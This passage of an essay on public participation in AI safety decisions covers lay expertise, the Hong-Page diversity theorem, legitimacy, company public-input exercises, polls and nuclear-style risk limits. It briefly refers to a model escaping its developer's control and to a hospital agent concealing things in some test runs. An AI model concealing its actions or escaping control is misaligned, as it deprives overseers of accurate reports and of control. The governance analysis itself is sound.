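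Public participation has to mean a share in a collective decision, rather than the individual consent that patients give before surgery. If every patient had to agree to a hospital's AI agent, one refusal could stop an agent that a million others wanted. Somebody also has to decide who takes part in the collective decision. That group might be the patients and staff for the hospital agent, but it is everyone on Earth for a model that could escape its developer's control.

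Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that the demand for this rests on weak grounds, because AI doesn't generally need the democratic justification that political power needs. His argument is convincing for most products, since anyone who dislikes a chatbot, for example, can stop using it. It is less convincing when people can't opt out. A patient in an ambulance can't refuse the hospital's software, and nobody can escape a worldwide loss of control over AI by declining to buy it.

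The argument from risk is a good one where people can't avoid the risk, but it justifies giving them a say only in how much risk is acceptable. It is no reason to think they can estimate how large the risk is.

### The sheep farmers and the AIDS activists

Some people who aren't officially recognised as experts can also help with the estimate. In the late 1980s, the British sociologist Brian Wynne studied the sheep farmers whom Collins and Evans discuss. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, heavy rain brought radioactive caesium down on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, and said the ban would last three weeks.

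Government scientists expected the caesium to bind to the soil, so that grass couldn't take it up. That happens in clay, but the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, so the grass kept taking up caesium and passing it to the sheep. Some restrictions lasted until 2012.

The farmers hadn't known about the soil chemistry either, but they knew about hill sheep. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, the farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition in pens and spoil the results. The scientists ignored them and later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, although the farmers needed that grass for the winter.

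Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had a serious fire in 1957. Officials insisted that it came from Chernobyl, but later accepted that about half came from older sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, although they couldn't have measured the share themselves.

Steven Epstein, an American sociologist, described another group of lay experts in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995). In the late 1980s, many Americans with AIDS joined drug trials because they had no other hope of treatment. Some trials gave half the patients a placebo or forbade them to take other medicines. Researchers set these rules to get clean comparisons, but patients had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were getting the drug, shared pills so that everyone got some of it, and took forbidden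 medicines in secret. Because of this, a strict protocol could produce messier data than a relaxed one.

Activists knew this because they and their friends were the patients. They also taught themselves virology and statistics. They argued for trials that admitted a wider range of people and let participants take other medicines, an approach some statisticians already preferred. By the early 1990s, activists had seats on the committees of the government's AIDS trial network.

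Both groups had specific knowledge that the scientists lacked. The farmers had spent their working lives with hill sheep, and the activists combined experience of the disease with a great deal of study. A shopkeeper in Cumbria was as much an outsider as the farmers but could not have helped with the bentonite experiment.

The activists also disagreed among themselves. In 1994, after years of campaigning for faster drug approval, some of the best-informed asked the FDA to require a larger trial of a new drug, saquinavir, before approving it. Other activists were furious. Epstein found that the activists who had learned the most science grew apart from those who hadn't. A patient who sits on an AI company's safety panel for five years could likewise end up thinking more like the panel than like other patients.

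A developer looking for this kind of knowledge should choose people for what they know. Suppose 1 adult in 500 has worked in a hospital during a serious computer failure. A random panel of 100 adults would have an 82% chance of including nobody with that experience (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). Calling some hospitals would be much easier. A night nurse might explain that staff copy the morning's drug doses from the screen at 6 a.m., so losing the computers for ten minutes then would do more harm than losing them for an hour at noon. The engineer could then test what the agent does at 6 a.m.

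Few routes for public participation exist. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. One of the significant gaps it identifies in the field is that the communities most affected by AI harms lack sufficient ways to take part.

### Can a diverse group beat the ablest?

Some democratic theorists make the stronger claim that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of the best individuals. They rely on a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*.

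Hong and Page simulated people searching for the highest number on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher has a rule made of three step sizes, such as 1, 5 and 11. She looks 1 place ahead, then 5, then 11, moves whenever she finds a higher number, and stops when none of the three steps helps. With step sizes from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 such rules. In a group, one member searches until she is stuck, the next starts from there, and they continue until nobody can find a higher number.

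In a 2004 simulation, Lu Hong and Scott Page scored each problem-solving rule alone, then compared a group of the ten best with ten chosen at random. The random group averaged about 94.5, and the ten best about 92.6. The best rules resembled one another, so the agents using them got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of top performers chosen from a big enough pool. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better and never moves to a worse one, that no individual always finds the best solution, and that whenever someone is stuck at a lesser solution, somebody in the population can improve on it. The random group wins because the top performers in a huge pool are all copies of the single best searcher, so together they do no better than one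 of them would alone.

Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, criticized the paper in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found a flaw in the theorem and argued that the repaired version is trivial. If somebody can always improve on any solution short of the best, a group large enough to include all the necessary people must reach the best one, and adding copies of a person who is stuck can't help. She also argued that the random group in the simulation did well because of its randomness, not its diversity.

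Defenders replied that a small extra assumption repairs the proof. The philosopher Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation's result. Thompson still seems right that the result depends mostly on the assumptions, but a simple theorem can be useful if its assumptions hold, so the important question is how often they do.

Patrick Grim, Singer and others changed the simulation in another paper that year. In the original, the numbers around the circle are random, so a rule that does well on one circle has no particular advantage on the next. The new version made neighbouring numbers more alike. Skill then carried over from one problem to another, and groups of the best searchers often beat the random groups. Testing AI agents is probably more like this version, since someone who is good at testing one agent will usually be fairly good at testing the next.

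The assumption of a shared goal is a bigger problem for applying the theorem to public participation. Two patients can understand a risk perfectly and still disagree about whether to accept it, so there is no single highest point on the circle for them to find together.

But a modest version of the claim is right, since a less skilled tester can improve a group by finding faults that the others miss. Suppose an agent has 100 faults, and three testers who trained together each find the same 70. If the company replaces one of them with a hospital's emergency planner who finds only 20, including 12 that the testers missed, the group finds 82. If all 20 were among the 70, the replacement would gain nothing. The planner helps because he knows about hospitals, and a randomly chosen stranger might not help at all.

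### Does taking part make a decision legitimate?

Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the institutions developing and governing AI face a crisis of legitimacy. Giving the public a role in shaping the technology, Rose argues, would bring it closer to people's expectations, ease their anxiety and encourage them to use it.

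"Legitimate" can mean that people accept a decision or that they have good reason to. Rose's proposal might achieve both, but a company that only wanted more customers could settle for acceptance by holding a well-publicised consultation and then releasing its product as already planned.

Mona Sloane and her colleagues call this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguish three kinds of participation: work, such as labeling images to train a model; consultation; and justice, which involves lasting relationships and a share of power. AI companies get a great deal of participation as work and some as consultation. An outsider could test whether a consultation mattered by asking what the company would have done if the public had said no. If the company can't name anything it would have done differently, the consultation gives nobody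 a reason to accept the decision.

Himmelreich makes a different objection, that most of this is redundant because democracies already have legislatures, courts and regulators. Adding panels takes up a lot of participants' time, and people with time to spare aren't a representative sample of society. Those who do take part may also overlook moral problems that don't affect them. He would rather make the agencies that govern AI more democratic.

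Himmelreich is largely right about rules for the whole industry, because one company's panel can't bind its rivals. OpenAI seems to agree, since it described experiments in public input as complements to government regulation rather than substitutes when it first offered to fund them (OpenAI, 2023). But a public panel is redundant only if a public body already makes the decision. In the United States, no regulator has to approve a new AI model before its release, so without public input the decision stays with the executives.

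Ireland has combined a citizens' panel with ordinary democracy. From late 2016, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge heard evidence on abortion over five weekends and recommended legalising it. A parliamentary committee reviewed the recommendation, and voters approved the necessary constitutional change by about two to one in May 2018. The proposal gained credibility from the panel's careful thinking and authority from the referendum. An AI company with a model ready for release would not wait 18 months for such a process, so a panel would have to answer general questions before any particular release.

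### What AI developers have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran one of the most careful experiments in public participation. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" A constitution here is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train a model.

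For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used the online platform Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

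The software sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the proportion of one group that agreed with it by the proportion of the other. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 95% in one and 60% in the other scores 0.57. The cut-off was about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule, but it was stricter, because no statement could pass with less than about 72% support in either group.

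About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's own, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on meeting the needs of disabled people. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. But the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

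Anthropic later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it treats as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. It doesn't appear to have held a similar public vote on this version.

The method has a serious gap when used for safety decisions, because it keeps what people agree on and drops the rest. According to Anthropic, the statements that failed for lack of consensus included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Safety decisions can raise the same sort of question, such as how much danger to patients is acceptable in return for better security. The researchers also removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because their chatbot couldn't report anything.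 An agent that can send emails could, so whether it should is now a practical question.

OpenAI started by paying outside teams to test ways of gathering public input. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten won $100,000 each. One team wrote guidelines, including one on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support from Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and most had great difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. A panel recruited online might therefore approve more risk than the public would. OpenAI then created a team to build public input into its models.

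That team's largest published exercise is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time.

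That figure may overstate how well the rulebook matches people's preferences. OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may partly explain why its judgments matched people's. Participants never saw the rulebook or the changes OpenAI eventually proposed, and they judged each reply without weighing one principle against another.

OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to change. According to a secondary account, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political material for a general audience. Many participants also wanted material tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass political targeting. Participants also supported erotica for adults, but OpenAI put off a decision on it.

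The refusal may well have been wise, since a person ranking four replies has no reason to think about what a million tailored messages could do to an election. But it also shows that OpenAI had the final say. The company says public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in its hierarchy of instructions, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules.

In 2023 Meta used a more thorough form of consultation, working with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They read briefing material, discussed chatbots in small groups, put questions to experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Most participants thought it was acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. Meta said the results would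 inform its work, but it doesn't appear to have published a list of products it changed because of them.

In 2025 the Stanford lab ran a forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta, with participants in India and the United States. Participants were fairly comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but more cautious about their use in medicine and finance. Those findings could be useful to a company planning to sell an agent to hospitals.

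In these exercises, the companies had already decided to build and sell a chatbot, and they asked participants how it should behave. None of the exercises decided whether a company could release a model, and no public panel appears to have played a part in the pauses of 2026.

Two proposals from 2026 would give citizens more power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose three constitutions for AI models after a three-month briefing. Companies could sell the federal government only models trained on one of the three. The council would have influence because federal contracts are valuable, although companies could still sell other models to everyone else. Experts in government and industry would write the briefing material, so the industry could influence the council before it met. Hélène Landemore,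 a political theorist at Yale who has used Hong and Page's work to defend democracy, goes further. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast frontier AI should advance.

### What polls can and can't settle

A national poll is quicker to run than an assembly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. In it, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

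The finding that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly is solid. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 65% around the end of May. But the polls differ on who is worried. Only about half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 66% of Republicans in YouGov's. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60, while YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to be content with the pace.

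Answers also depend on the options people are given. A December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked voters who should oversee AI. The tech industry came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments and Congress, but the reported results include no scientific body. A survey by a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, Future of Life Institute (2025), asked who should decide on the development of very advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and technology companies came fourth.

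People's worries about AI also vary. Ron Theusch, a truck driver featured in coverage of the AP-NORC poll, most feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher, worried about children. Delaying a hospital agent would not address either concern. Austin also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data center construction. As she describes it, the poll combined the two issues, so someone who objects only to a data center next door might say yes.

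An informed panel can deal with these problems, because its members have time to learn what the agent does, hear from the engineer and the executives, and consider what patients would lose if the company waited. Poll respondents answer in a few seconds and never have to defend their answers to anyone who disagrees. But a panel is less precise. A random panel of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a random poll of 1,000. Even if 55 panel members would release the agent, most of the public might refuse. People who agree to give up several weekends may also differ from those who decline, and matching them by age and income doesn't correct for that.

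A company should trust a poll for the broad direction of public opinion and a panel for a considered answer to a specific question. The panel's margin of error hardly matters if 90 of 100 members reach the same conclusion after hearing both sides.

### Setting a limit without judging the tests

A public panel can decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and leave experts to work out whether a system stays below that level. To do this, it doesn't need to understand the engineer's 400 test runs as well as she does, which it might not manage even after months spent on one agent.

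The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did something similar for reactors. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it started work on safety goals, held workshops, and invited public comments on a draft. The final policy, issued in August 1986, sets two goals in ordinary language. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways to generate electricity.

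The commission then said that, for an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

About 5 in every 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first limit comes to 5 in 10 million a year. If 10,000 people lived within a mile of a plant, ordinary accidents would kill about five of them a year. Under that limit, the plant could kill no more than one every 200 years on average. People can have an opinion on whether that is safe enough without understanding how a reactor works.

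Engineers turned these limits into targets they could use in calculations. One is that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors running, that allows about one such accident a century.

Presidential appointees, rather than a panel of citizens, made the final choice, and the goals guide the agency's rules but aren't a strict test for each plant. The numbers also leave out some of what people care about. The Fukushima accident in 2011 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but its radiation killed very few, if any. A plant could meet both numerical limits and still make a region uninhabitable. A public panel might have noticed that the limits don't account for people losing their homes.

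AI has nothing comparable yet. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from trusted outsiders, including their governments where appropriate. Most of the thresholds they have set since then describe what a model can do or how many people it could harm, without giving an acceptable probability. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies should use risk limits mainly to help set capability limits, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

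Surveys don't supply the missing number either. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Taken literally, that sets the acceptable risk at zero, which no car or medicine could meet. Asking people for a probability wouldn't work much better, because few have a clear sense of the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The nuclear regulator solved this by comparing the new risk with familiar ones. A panel could do the same by asking how much an agent should be allowed to add to the deaths that hospital computer failures already cause.

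Such a limit can make some disagreements between experts irrelevant. The engineer and the emergency planner each put the risk of a patient's death within a year at 1%, but combining the figure each knew best gave 10%. If a panel set the limit at 0.1%, the agent would fail on all three estimates, and nobody would need to settle which was right. With a limit of 5%, the agent would pass on either person's own estimate but fail on the combined one, so the company would have to find out more.

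A limit also avoids most of the delay that critics of participation worry about. The nuclear goals took seven years to develop, but the regulator has used them for decades. A panel could meet every two years to set limits for hospitals, schools and power companies without delaying the release of any particular model. It would have to meet sooner if a new kind of system created a danger it hadn't considered.

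The panel would also have to define concealment. If it allowed concealment in up to 5% of runs without saying whether vague reports count, the executives could meet the limit by excluding the vague reports that the engineer counted, which would cut her figure from 7% to 2%.
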